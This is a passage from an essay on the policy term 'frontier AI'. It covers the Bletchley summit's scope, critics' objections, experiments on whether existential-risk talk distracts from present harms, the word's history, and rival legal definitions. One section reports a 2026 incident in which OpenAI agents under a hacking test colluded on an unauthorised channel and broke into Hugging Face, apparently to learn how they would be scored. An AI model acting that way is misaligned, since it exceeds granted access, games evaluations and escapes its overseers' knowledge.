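| A leading chatbot gives racially biased answers | Yes | No |
| A bioengineering model helps someone design a pathogen | Yes, as dangerous narrow AI | Yes |
| A chatbot a generation behind the leaders helps with a cyberattack | No | Yes |
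| A bank's software unfairly turns down a loan | Presumably not | No |

The relative definition limited the general-purpose models under discussion to the best ones, and so to the companies that could afford to build them. The summit's practical work was limited in the same way. The leading developers that published their safety policies for the summit were the same seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July. The critics are right about this limit, although smaller developers of dangerous narrow AI were also within scope in principle.

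The government's definition doesn't explain the column on risk. Under that definition, biased answers from GPT-4 were a risk of frontier AI, and the discussion paper treated them as one. They were secondary at the summit because officials chose to concentrate on misuse and loss of control. Officials could have chosen differently without changing the definition. The danger-based definition would have left them less freedom, since it makes severe risks to public safety part of what "frontier" means. The critics' second claim therefore fits the July paper's use of the term better than the summit's.

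This defence of the word may be too simple. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, called the government "precise" about the scope, but also reported that the summit had made long-term risks more prominent in the debate. People heard "frontier AI" that autumn in speeches about weapons and loss of control, and probably few of them looked up the definition, so the term may have come to suggest those risks. Still, getting the summit to spend more time on bias would have required changing the agenda, and renaming the models would not have done that.

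The last case in the table is closest to what the signatories of the open letter cared about. The summit left out lending, hiring and policing software both because it is usually built for one purpose, often by firms that nobody would call frontier developers, and because its harms were outside the summit's two categories of risk. Broadening the risks alone would have brought in biased chatbots but still excluded lending software.

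### Was it a division of labour?

The government replied that its summit would complement other efforts without duplicating them. It insisted that leaving out bias, misinformation and automation did not mean they mattered less.

There are good arguments for this narrow focus. A two-day meeting on every harm from AI would probably have achieved little on any of them. Biological misuse and loss of control also had fewer international forums than other harms. China attended the summit, but it does not belong to the OECD, the G7 or the Council of Europe, and a risk that crosses borders is harder to manage without it. Unfair lending, by contrast, happens mostly under one country's laws, so a government can stop it without an agreement with China.

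But this division of labour could work only if other forums dealt with the remaining harms. In October 2023 the government could point mostly to advice, voluntary principles, a treaty still under negotiation and a white paper. The signatories of the CDT statement wanted enforceable rules because, in their view, voluntary measures had already failed to prevent these harms. They therefore saw the reliance on other forums as part of the problem.

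Those most concerned about frontier risks didn't get enforceable rules from the summit either, since the companies' agreement on testing was voluntary. But extreme risks got more attention and institutional support, with two days of world leaders' time, a scientific report, a promise of further summits and a new British institute devoted mostly to them. Participants said in the chair's summary that addressing frontier risks and addressing existing harms were "not mutually exclusive". This is true of the risks themselves, but ministers' time and officials' budgets are limited, and the critics objected to how the government had spent them.

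### Evidence on distraction

Many people had made this complaint more generally, arguing that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is doing now. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment, quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint is partly a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it.

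*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely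 and how serious those outcomes would be.

Reading about existential threats made people more worried about them, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not fall, as it should have if the distraction claim were right. In the first experiment, their rating of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. The increase in the third was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses tested.

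Only one result, from the second experiment, might support the claim of distraction. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After the correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The same people also rated present harms as more likely, though that result was much weaker. Neither effect appeared in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

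In the third experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Hoes told the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

This is good evidence about members of the public who read a few headlines, but the open letter was about a prime minister, his officials and a guest list. A survey participant can rate two risks highly, while a minister who adds a subject to a two-day agenda usually has to drop another. Reading five headlines is also a weak treatment compared with a year of letters, speeches and summits, and the experiments began three months after Bletchley Park, so the control group had lived through that year too. Testing the letter's claim would require comparing what governments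 spent on different harms, or how many rules they passed, before and after the summit. The experiments do suggest that the public had not lost interest in bias and job losses, so critics can't attribute any neglect of those harms by officials to a lack of concern among voters.

### "Imaginary" risks, three years later

Stilgoe's other complaint was about the risks themselves, and participants in the summit's own roundtable on loss of control partly agreed with him. The group, chaired by Singapore's minister for communications, Josephine Teo, described current systems as "relatively easily controlled"; they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning and could do little in the real world. According to the roundtable's summary, current models posed no existential risk. It was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but there wasn't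 enough evidence to rule it out. The discussion paper observed that AI agents often got stuck in loops, but that future ones might carry out cyberattacks on their own.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes OpenAI's discovery on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried out the attack. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public by then.

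METR, which was called ARC Evals when it worked with the British taskforce, investigated the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test would be scored.

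The incident fell far short of human extinction, and it happened during a test that a company had set up to bring out hacking skills. METR's explanation suggests that the agents had a much narrower goal than taking power from people. But nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and the company running them didn't know for some days what they had done. In 2023 an event like this would have been a reasonable example of the loss-of-control risks that critics called speculative, and by August 2026 investigations of one had been published.

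The evidence on misuse is more indirect. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the level above "High" in its safety framework. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and a critic could say that it advertises the model's power. But the rating also had a downside for OpenAI, which limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A rating describes what a model could help an attacker do, which is weaker evidence than an actual attack.

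"Mostly imaginary" was a defensible description of what the models of 2023 could do, but it now looks like a poor judgement on whether governments should have been preparing, at least for cyberattacks and for agents that go beyond their instructions. The risk of extinction is still disputed, and neither of these events is evidence about biological weapons. They also don't show that the summit prevented anything. Critics can reasonably point out that three years of voluntary testing did not stop a leading developer's agents from breaking into another company.

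For these dangers, the focus on a few developers now looks well chosen, because the incident and the rating both involve OpenAI, one of the companies the summit focused on. They also strengthen a complaint that the letter and the CDT statement share. The statement's signatories objected to companies that "assign and mark their own homework", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test that OpenAI was running.

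None of this helps someone who lost a job or a loan because of faulty software. The case for acting on those harms rested on evidence about hiring, credit and policing, which is as strong as it was before the attack on Hugging Face. The critics who dismissed extreme risks didn't need to do so to make that case. Their claim about priorities remains, and it has gained some support if observers were right that the AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias.

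## The objection to "frontier" as a metaphor

Most critics of "frontier AI" objected to what companies and governments did with the term. Two texts object to the word "frontier" itself. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024), an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, calls on readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". The Scottish AI Summit lists Gina Helfrich as programme manager of the Centre for Technomoral Futures at the University of Edinburgh. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) traces the word back to the American West and calls it a "scary metaphor". Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, published the essay in *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, and then on Schneier's website on 29 February.

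Helfrich's title makes two claims: that a choice of words can do harm, and that this is reason enough to give up "frontier AI". The first supports the second only if there is evidence that "frontier" brings something objectionable to readers' minds and that this changes what they think or do about AI. Dropping the word must also do less harm than keeping it, since researchers and officials already use it to find and understand one another's work. Without such evidence, a reader could agree that the frontier has an ugly history and still see no reason to drop the term.

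### The frontier in American myth

In the nineteenth century, Americans used "frontier" for the moving edge of white settlement. In an 1893 essay, the historian Frederick Jackson Turner made it the central explanation of the country's history. As Schneier and Sanders summarise his theory, the chance to go west had shaped American culture, government, national spirit and even the struggle over slavery. In his account, it also made settlers self-reliant and let any white man gain economic and political standing if he was willing to cross dangerous country.

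Turner saw some of the costs, but many of the people he influenced only celebrated the frontier. Theodore Roosevelt used the idea, along with his belief in white supremacy, to justify expansion to the west and then, through the Spanish-American War, across the Pacific. Calling the land "open" meant ignoring the people who already lived there. In the 1980s Patricia Nelson Limerick and other historians in a movement called the New Western History began to describe the frontier as an excuse that white settlers used to take what they wanted and keep their advantage over everyone else.

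The image has also been used to promote science. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, called science an "endless frontier" in a report to the president. He argued that the federal government had helped to open up the West and, now that the land had run out, should use public money to do the same for research. Five years later Congress created the National Science Foundation, which still funds much of the country's basic research. Nerlich, who mentions Bush in her history of the phrase "frontier AI", connects the "cutting-edge" sense of "frontier" to the mythology of the frontier, which she traces from the Wild West to *Star Trek*'s "final frontier".

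Politicians have kept the word in use. John F. Kennedy called his programme the "New Frontier", and a more recent bill to expand research funding was called the Endless Frontier Act. The 2023 forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* cited both names as evidence that "frontier" is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats. Schneier and Sanders leave out Bush and Kennedy, which makes their history rather one-sided. Bush used the frontier in his report to argue that the government should do more, not that it should let private companies take what they wanted.

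### A "permission structure"

Schneier and Sanders call the frontier a "permission structure", a story that lets people feel entitled to do what they would otherwise recognise as wrong. In this story, land is empty and belongs to whoever gets there first, so taking it doesn't feel like theft and waiting for the law to catch up looks foolish. Their clearest example is the California gold rush. Miners trespassed on public land, yet the authorities let them stake private claims to the minerals they found and even exploit the water rights.

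They see the same behaviour on the early internet, which people also called a frontier. John Perry Barlow, who helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation to defend civil liberties online, wrote that this frontier, unlike earlier ones, "has no end". Companies then rushed in. Uber and Airbnb exploited loopholes in local taxi and hotel laws or ignored them. The Federal Trade Commission did little for years about antitrust abuses by Amazon, Facebook and Google, and the law shielded the big platforms from punishment for what their users posted.

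Schneier and Sanders compare data, the resource that AI companies want, to water in the West. By February 2024, developers had trained their models on copyrighted work with an untested legal justification, and none had faced a significant penalty. (In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites.) Some AI companies also hoped that the legal protection for platforms would cover what their chatbots wrote. Schneier and Sanders also cite the dozens of Kenyans whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, some of it describing murder and child abuse. They say that this can't be equated with slavery, but they consider it a familiar kind of exploitation.

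The essay also argues that Americans who believed in their "manifest destiny" to expand across the continent came to believe that other countries' rules didn't apply to them. Schneier and Sanders fear that the same attitude will lead Americans to justify an AI arms race with China, allowing themselves weapons that they would call dangerous in a rival's hands. They also think frontiers seem to promise growth without losses, because the losses fall on other people. In the West they fell mainly on native peoples, and in AI they may fall on low-paid data workers and employees who lose their jobs to automation.

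All this shows that companies bend rules when there is a lot of money to be made, but not that the image of a frontier helped them do it. A ride-hailing company has an obvious motive for ignoring taxi laws, whether or not anyone has compared the internet to the West. Jacobin printed a summary above the essay claiming that AI's owners have "time and again" used the image to declare themselves answerable to no law. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard research centre where both writers are affiliates, likewise summarised the essay as saying that big tech uses the frontier idea to excuse exploitation and a lack of oversight. But Schneier and Sanders don't quote any company doing so. Their closest example is Barlow, who was a civil liberties campaigner.

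The essay also mixes two images, one of AI as a territory that companies race to occupy and one of a research field with a few models at its leading edge. Schneier and Sanders mostly attack talk of AI as humanity's "next frontier", which uses the first image, while "frontier model" uses the second. They connect the two by saying that people called foundation models "frontier AI" as early as 2018, but the examples Nerlich found from that year don't name a class of models.

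Many of the people who wrote the documents that established "frontier AI" in 2023 wanted more oversight of AI developers, which counts against the claim about lawlessness. The closest thing to a permission structure in those documents is probably Anthropic's argument in *Core views* for staying near the frontier, which does justify building something risky. But that argument depends on a claim about which models have the most serious problems, and it would be just as strong or weak if Anthropic had written "the most capable models".

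Schneier and Sanders end by proposing a public alternative to the companies' models, better conditions for data workers, international cooperation, and perhaps a cap on corporate profits or a basic income paid for by automation. They don't ask anyone to stop saying "frontier", which they treat as a symptom of the problem. Someone who rejected their account of the metaphor could still support all of these policies.

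### Do readers still see the West?

Metaphors lose their imagery with use. Few people who call a hospital "cutting-edge" are thinking of a blade. People have used "frontier" to mean "pioneering" since at least 1955, so it has had a long time to lose its imagery too. If readers take "frontier model" to mean only "leading model", the term can't influence them by evoking the history of the West.

*In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a 2026 book about the AI industry's "race to replace you", supports this view. It argues that people have abused "artificial general intelligence" past the point of usefulness, and coins "the Obsoleting Machine" to replace it. Yet it explains frontier models simply as "systems at the cutting edge", without further comment. A critic of the industry who was looking for loaded terms evidently didn't consider "frontier" one of them.

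Other readers do notice the image. The 2023 forum post reports that one person associated "frontier" with American expansion and colonialism. However, a specialist had asked this person about terminology, which may have made them think about a word they would normally overlook.

A stronger example comes from a writer who likes the metaphor. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, a newsletter post of 1 August, Pethokoukis (2026) asks who decides "who gets to cross" and complains that the AI safety establishment is "already printing the permission slips". James Pethokoukis favours economic growth and sees much of the opposition to AI as opposition to human freedom. He treats the frontier as a place that people should be free to enter and regulators as standing in the way. Schneier and Sanders had warned about something very close to this two years earlier. But Pethokoukis is a commentator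 and doesn't speak for a developer, and he had to write "America's new frontier" to bring the West back into "frontier models". The metaphor seems to be dormant in the technical term, though a writer can deliberately revive it.

The word may also have different associations outside the United States. In British English, a frontier is often a border between two countries, where officials check people's papers. Readers who picture that kind of frontier would expect to need permission there. The British government hosted the summit that did much to spread the term, and critics of the metaphor haven't shown that its audience thought of settlers.

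Nerlich also noticed that the definitions of 2023 turned a hopeful word, one that suggested boldly going where nobody had gone before, into a "danger ahead" sign. She compared the result to the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. Both readings were still around in the summer of 2026. Wakefield (2026) linked the word with panic in the title *Frontier Panic*, while the title of Pethokoukis's post, published two days later, linked it with national promise. Wakefield wrote about the calls for tighter safeguards, or even a shutdown, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Both writers compare the alarm over AI with the alarm over climate change.

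The change that Nerlich describes weakens the case against the word, because it is hard to see how anyone could take a warning as permission. The case still has some force, since danger was part of the old myth too, and Turner's settler earned his standing by facing it. Similarly, a company that calls its own product potentially catastrophic can look brave for building it. But the warning also gives governments a reason to step in, and they used it that way at Bletchley Park.

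### What experiments say about wording

The Institute for Law & AI says that arguments over AI terms, including framings and metaphors, are not "just semantics". This is clearly true of legal definitions, but whether the associations of a word like "frontier" also matter is a psychological question.

Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky ran the best-known experiments on metaphor and policy in 2011. They gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city. The reports contained the same facts but described crime either as a beast preying on the city or as a virus infecting it. People who read the beast version were more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals, while those who read the virus version were more likely to suggest social reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that this gap was larger than the one between Democrats and Republicans, and that people thought the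 crime figures, not the metaphor, had persuaded them.

That result may not be reliable. In 2014 Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran four experiments with a better design. They added a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people what they preferred before reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favor law enforcement more, whichever version they saw.

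Even if the original result holds, "frontier" is a less promising case for finding a similar effect. Describing crime as a beast suggests hunting it down, and describing it as a virus suggests treating it, but "frontier" might suggest free land, public investment or border guards. The crime reports also used the metaphor to describe the problem itself, while readers usually see "frontier" in a fixed phrase, often with a definition next to it.

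There is some evidence that labels affect how people see AI. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie cite research in which people associated higher competence with "artificial intelligence" than with "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". They mainly object to words that make software sound human, such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating". They recall that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976. He thought that a researcher who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" was assuming what he had to prove, and should call it "G0034" until he could show that it understood something.

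McDermott's test is useful for judging "frontier". Saying that a program "understands" may misdescribe what it does, whereas calling a model "frontier" describes where it stands in relation to others, which people can check by comparing the models. When the description is accurate, the word may still flatter the developer, but it doesn't misdescribe the machine. A company that called a mediocre model "frontier" would be misleading people and should be corrected.

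Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the word "frontier" itself, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the same proposed law to several groups, calling the models "frontier", "most advanced" or "highly capable", and ask how strictly the government should supervise the developers. The effect would probably be small, since even the five headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments moved people's ratings only modestly, and one adjective is a much weaker treatment. The results would be weak evidence of how the word affects officials, who may have seen it every day for three years.

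### The proposal to drop the term

Schneier and Sanders use the term themselves. In their essay's discussion of copyright, they refer to "modern frontier AI models" without scare quotes.

Jonas Schuett, who had co-written the July 2023 summary of *Frontier AI Regulation*, cited Helfrich without describing or answering her criticism. The terminology section of his article *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, in the version published in October 2024, notes in one sentence that "the term has also been criticized", cites her, and moves on to other terms. Schuett knew of alternatives, since he discusses "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" in the next paragraph and observes elsewhere that some of the relevant literature doesn't use "frontier AI". But he was advising companies that had adopted the term, and a different name would have made the article harder for them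 to find.

Philosophers who work on AI ethics might have been more receptive. Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, put the term in the title of *Frontier AI Ethics* that April (Lazar, 2024). The paper discusses how the new models were likely to change society over the next five to ten years. Lazar wanted to avoid treating them as more of the same or looking past them to future systems that might threaten human survival. His "frontier" therefore suggests neither catastrophe nor conquest. The paper appeared too close to Helfrich's for its title to count as a response. A year later, though, the first sentence of *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, his essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, again refers to "frontier" AI systems without comment. The essay answers people who say that this kind of ethics feeds hype and draws attention away from present harms. Lazar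 therefore knew the critics' concerns well, but he apparently didn't think the word was part of the problem.

Some philosophers still argue that the industry's vocabulary is harmful. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) says that misleading language about AI can systematically benefit powerful actors while already vulnerable people bear the risks, and that those who keep using it can be guilty of "wilful disregard". One of its examples is "hallucination", which image-processing researchers once used for false but sometimes useful outputs. Critics could extend the argument to "frontier", but they would first have to show that the word misleads people. The paper also concludes that calls for better communication are not enough, which is a problem for any proposal that only changes a name.

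Meanwhile, the term has become part of the language of legislation. Michelle Lopes Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes lawmakers trying to decide which "frontier models" need extra safety requirements. Three American states and the European Union already have statutes on the most capable models. Maldonado worries that a definition could be too broad or too narrow, and she proposes one that changes as the models improve, but she keeps the name. Anyone who wanted to follow Helfrich's advice now would need another word for the models these laws cover, and would probably have to explain that it meant "frontier models".

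## Rival names, and the definitions tested on the same models

Applying different definitions of "frontier AI" to the same models tests the charge that the term is vague. If the definitions mostly agree on which models qualify, their differences in wording matter little. If they don't, two people who both want rules for frontier AI may have different models in mind.

Four definitions are worth comparing:

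- Anderljung and colleagues counted any foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.
- The Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, counted large models that can do many tasks and exceed the most advanced existing models.
- The British government, for the Bletchley summit, counted general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.
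- A compute threshold counts any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a figure that American officials and legislators later adopted.

Two of the four test cases are real models, GPT-4 as it stood in July 2023 and Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated in June 2025 that OpenAI had used about 2×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. xAI used about 4.6×10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, 23 times as much. The other two cases are types of model. One is an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, that in 2026 can do what the leading models could do four months earlier. The other is a narrow model that designs toxic molecules, like the drug-discovery system that Anderljung and colleagues described.

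| Model | Could be severely dangerous (July 2023 paper) | Exceeds the most advanced existing models (Forum, 2023) | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models (summit) | More than 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in July 2023 | No, in its authors' judgement | No | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 at its release | Probably | Only if it beat every other model | Probably | Yes |
| Open-weight model four months behind the leaders in 2026 | Depends on what it can do | No | No | Depends on its compute |
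| Narrow model that designs toxic molecules | No | No | No | No |

GPT-4 was probably the best-known AI model in the world in July 2023, but it counted as a frontier model only under the summit's definition. Anderljung and colleagues thought the models then in use did not appear dangerous enough to qualify. The Forum required a model to exceed the most advanced existing models, and GPT-4 was one of those. OpenAI had trained it with only a fifth of the compute that the threshold requires. The summit's definition includes GPT-4 because a model only has to match the most advanced models, including itself.

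The July paper's classification of GPT-4 is the least secure of the four. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that they lacked "certainty about the capabilities of existing systems", and their definition covers models that *could* be dangerous. A more cautious reader might have accepted all the test results and still included GPT-4.

According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, so it is easy to classify under the compute threshold. One option in the July paper was to treat every foundation model above that figure as potentially dangerous, which would have included Grok 3 before anyone had tested it. Under the Forum's definition, it had to beat every other model on the day of its release, and whether it did depends on the tests used. Under the summit's definition, it only had to match the most advanced models, which it probably did.

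The definitions disagree most about the open-weight model. It is behind the leaders, so it fails both relative definitions. Its rank doesn't matter under the danger-based definition. If the leading models of four months earlier could help with a serious attack, so can this one, and the developer can't take it back after publishing the weights. The model may or may not meet the compute threshold. Maldonado lists several methods for making a small model that inherits much of a larger one's behaviour, including distillation, in which a developer trains the small model on the larger model's output. A developer who distils someone else's model may need far less than 10^26 FLOP.

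Even people who favour a relative definition might not exclude this model. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, describes frontier models as the state of the art and lists one from each of seven companies, including DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3. Sexton apparently treats the frontier as a group of leading companies' best models, which don't have to match one another. The open-weight model would probably also qualify under the Frontier Model Forum's present definition, which only requires a model to outperform those that have been in wide use for at least a year, although the Forum's 2023 definition would have excluded it.

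All four definitions clearly exclude the narrow model, a system for designing molecules, even though it could produce recipes for chemical weapons. Three of them require a broad range of abilities or a foundation model trained on broad data. The fourth, the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, also included such a requirement when it was proposed, and a system for designing molecules would use far less compute than that anyway. The summit had to add such systems to its agenda separately.

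The legal scholar Jonas Schuett has suggested that a good legal definition should cover everything that needs regulating and nothing else, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. None of the four definitions meets all these criteria. The compute threshold is the most precise and practicable, but the least flexible. The danger-based definition comes closest to what a regulator cares about, but somebody has to judge the danger before the rule applies. The summit's definition is easy to understand and adapts as the technology changes, but it gives no way to decide whether one model "matches" another. The comparison supports the charge that the term is vague more than the charge that each definition is, since most of the disagreement in the table comes from people defining different things.

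### When a rival overtakes a model

Under the summit's definition, GPT-4 stopped being frontier once other models had clearly overtaken it, but it was no less dangerous than before.

Matthijs Maas, who compiled the Institute for Law & AI's review of terms, warned that writing a definition like the summit's into law could leave a regulatory gap around harmful capabilities that are no longer at the technical frontier. Suppose that in January a company releases a model that can help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, and in May two rivals release much better models. Under the summit's definition, the January model may no longer be frontier, but people can still use it, and they have had four months to find better prompts and connect it to other software.

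There are good reasons to let a model leave the category. A separate LawAI paper on legal definitions suggests that "frontier" could mean models that regulators do not yet understand well, so a model would stop being frontier once they knew enough about it. American law already treats chemicals this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs permission. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) compares a relative definition with the approval of generic drugs, which get a lighter review if the manufacturer can show that they closely resemble an approved drug.

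In both of these systems, a product gets easier treatment because people have learned more about it or a close equivalent. Nobody learns anything about an older model from a rival's release. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a model with uncertain risks might be declared free of severe risk after about 12 months of monitoring, if no clear evidence of such risks had appeared. The Forum also uses 12 months, but it measures how long a better model has been in wide use, so an old model can leave the Forum's category without anybody having monitored it.

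A model can also stop counting as frontier AI under the danger-based definition. Anderljung and colleagues expected the category to change as society improved its defences. If software companies repaired the flaws that a model was good at finding, for example, the model might no longer pose a severe risk. But regulators would have to reassess old models, which a relative definition doesn't require.

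### Official names without the word "frontier"

Bodies that chose other names should have avoided the confusion if the word "frontier" caused it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is an established term for goods with both civilian and military uses, but the definition LawAI quotes from the order includes no reason for preferring it.

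The order's definition was close to that of the July paper. It covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; and the evasion of human control. Anderljung and colleagues had given close equivalents of all three, plus a fourth, personalised disinformation.

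The order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for the reporting rules, and it set a threshold of 10^26 operations to apply until the department did so. When the Bletchley summit opened two days later, GPT-4 was among the models officials had come to discuss, but it fell below the American reporting threshold. The difference came from the threshold, since an order about "frontier models" with the same threshold would have covered the same companies.

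The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so some narrow models could qualify. The toxic-molecule designer probably still would not have qualified, because it works with chemical structures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU AI Act has a category for the most capable general-purpose models, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The EU kept the term "general-purpose AI" from drafts of the Act that predate the common use of "frontier AI" in policy. Schuett notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that "general-purpose" emphasizes how many things a model can do, while "frontier" emphasizes how it compares with other models.

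The Act puts a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. GPT-4 was trained with about twice that amount. According to Sexton, at least 30 models had passed the European threshold by June 2025, while only a handful were thought to have passed 10^26 FLOP. European law therefore covered many more models than it would have with a 10^26 threshold, and the difference again came from the number rather than the category's name.

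Maldonado reports that the Act also defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is inferior to them. An old model could therefore leave the category after its rivals improve, much as GPT-4 does under the summit's definition. The European Commission can also consider other evidence, including how many people use a model, and wide use might be a reason to keep a model in the category.

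The EU's code of practice narrows "systemic risk" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These closely resemble the four examples of July 2023. Critics who think "frontier" limits attention to extreme risks would find much the same limit in the EU's category, even though it doesn't use the word.

The International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley Park requested and Yoshua Bengio led, used a wider category. Its first full edition, in January 2025, dealt with "general-purpose AI" and explained that this kind of AI had advanced especially fast. That explains why it left out narrow AI, but not why it avoided the term "frontier". The wider term allowed the report to include older and smaller models, and it covered bias, jobs, privacy and copyright as well as weapons and loss of control. Choosing a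 wide category was also easier for a scientific report, which imposes no duties on the companies whose models it discusses. A legislature that did the same would have to decide whether small developers should follow the same rules as OpenAI.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argues that developers should publish "highly capable foundation models" only after considering how people might misuse them and whether there are safer ways to get the benefits of openness. According to Maas, Seger and her colleagues preferred this name for much the same reason that he worried about a regulatory gap. A model meets their definition if it performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. Because the definition compares models mainly with people, a model would not lose its status when a rival improves. This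 suits their subject, because a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. But the category would grow every year, and eventually it might include almost every language model that people use.

### The word in the law of 2025 and 2026

California kept the word "frontier" in SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law's strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York amended its law in March 2026 to use California's language, and Illinois uses the same definition. The term has a much clearer meaning in these states than it did in 2023, since the definition includes Grok 3 and excludes GPT-4.

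Maldonado sees "no strong technical basis" for the figure, though LawAI does give a reason for it. The most capable models had used 5×10^25 FLOP or less, so 10^26 was a step beyond them. That reasoning applied only briefly. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under California's definition, a model stays frontier however many others overtake it. This makes the risk of a regulatory gap smaller than under a relative definition, but "frontier" will gradually stop meaning what most people think it means.

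Legislators had tried to deal with this problem in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The version that the state senate passed that May also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. An efficient open-weight model might have met that test. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the test and excluded models that cost $100 million or less to train. That exclusion would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. SB 53 has neither provision, although it requires the state to reconsider its definitions every year.

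A precise rule can also fail to serve its purpose. Maas gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which banned countries from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry such weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Similarly, an AI developer might escape a compute threshold, even unintentionally, by distilling a dangerous model into a much smaller one.

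At the other extreme, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) defines frontier AI very broadly. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had asked Jack Stilgoe for evidence that OpenAI coined the term three years earlier. The report defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed threshold for compute or parameters. It includes models at the frontier "in general-purpose or specialized domains" and the agents and robots that people build on them.

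This is the only definition discussed here that might include the toxic-molecule designer, provided it was among the best systems in its field. It also includes products that American model rules can miss. Sexton points out that rules about models won't cover OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork, which are agentic systems, not frontier models. The World Internet Conference's risks are equally broad, extending to employment and education. Its writers wanted to compare how prepared 24 countries were and didn't need to tell any company whether it had broken a law. A regulator using the same definition would spend much of its time arguing about the boundaries of each specialised field.

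### The case for a loose term

Disagreement of this kind is common in AI policy. Of the 101 definitions in Maas's review, about twenty are of "artificial general intelligence", six are of "frontier model" and one is of "WIDGET" ("Wildly Intelligent Device for Generalized Expertise and Technical Skills"). These counts partly reflect how much people have written about each term. Maas also found that people often used "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

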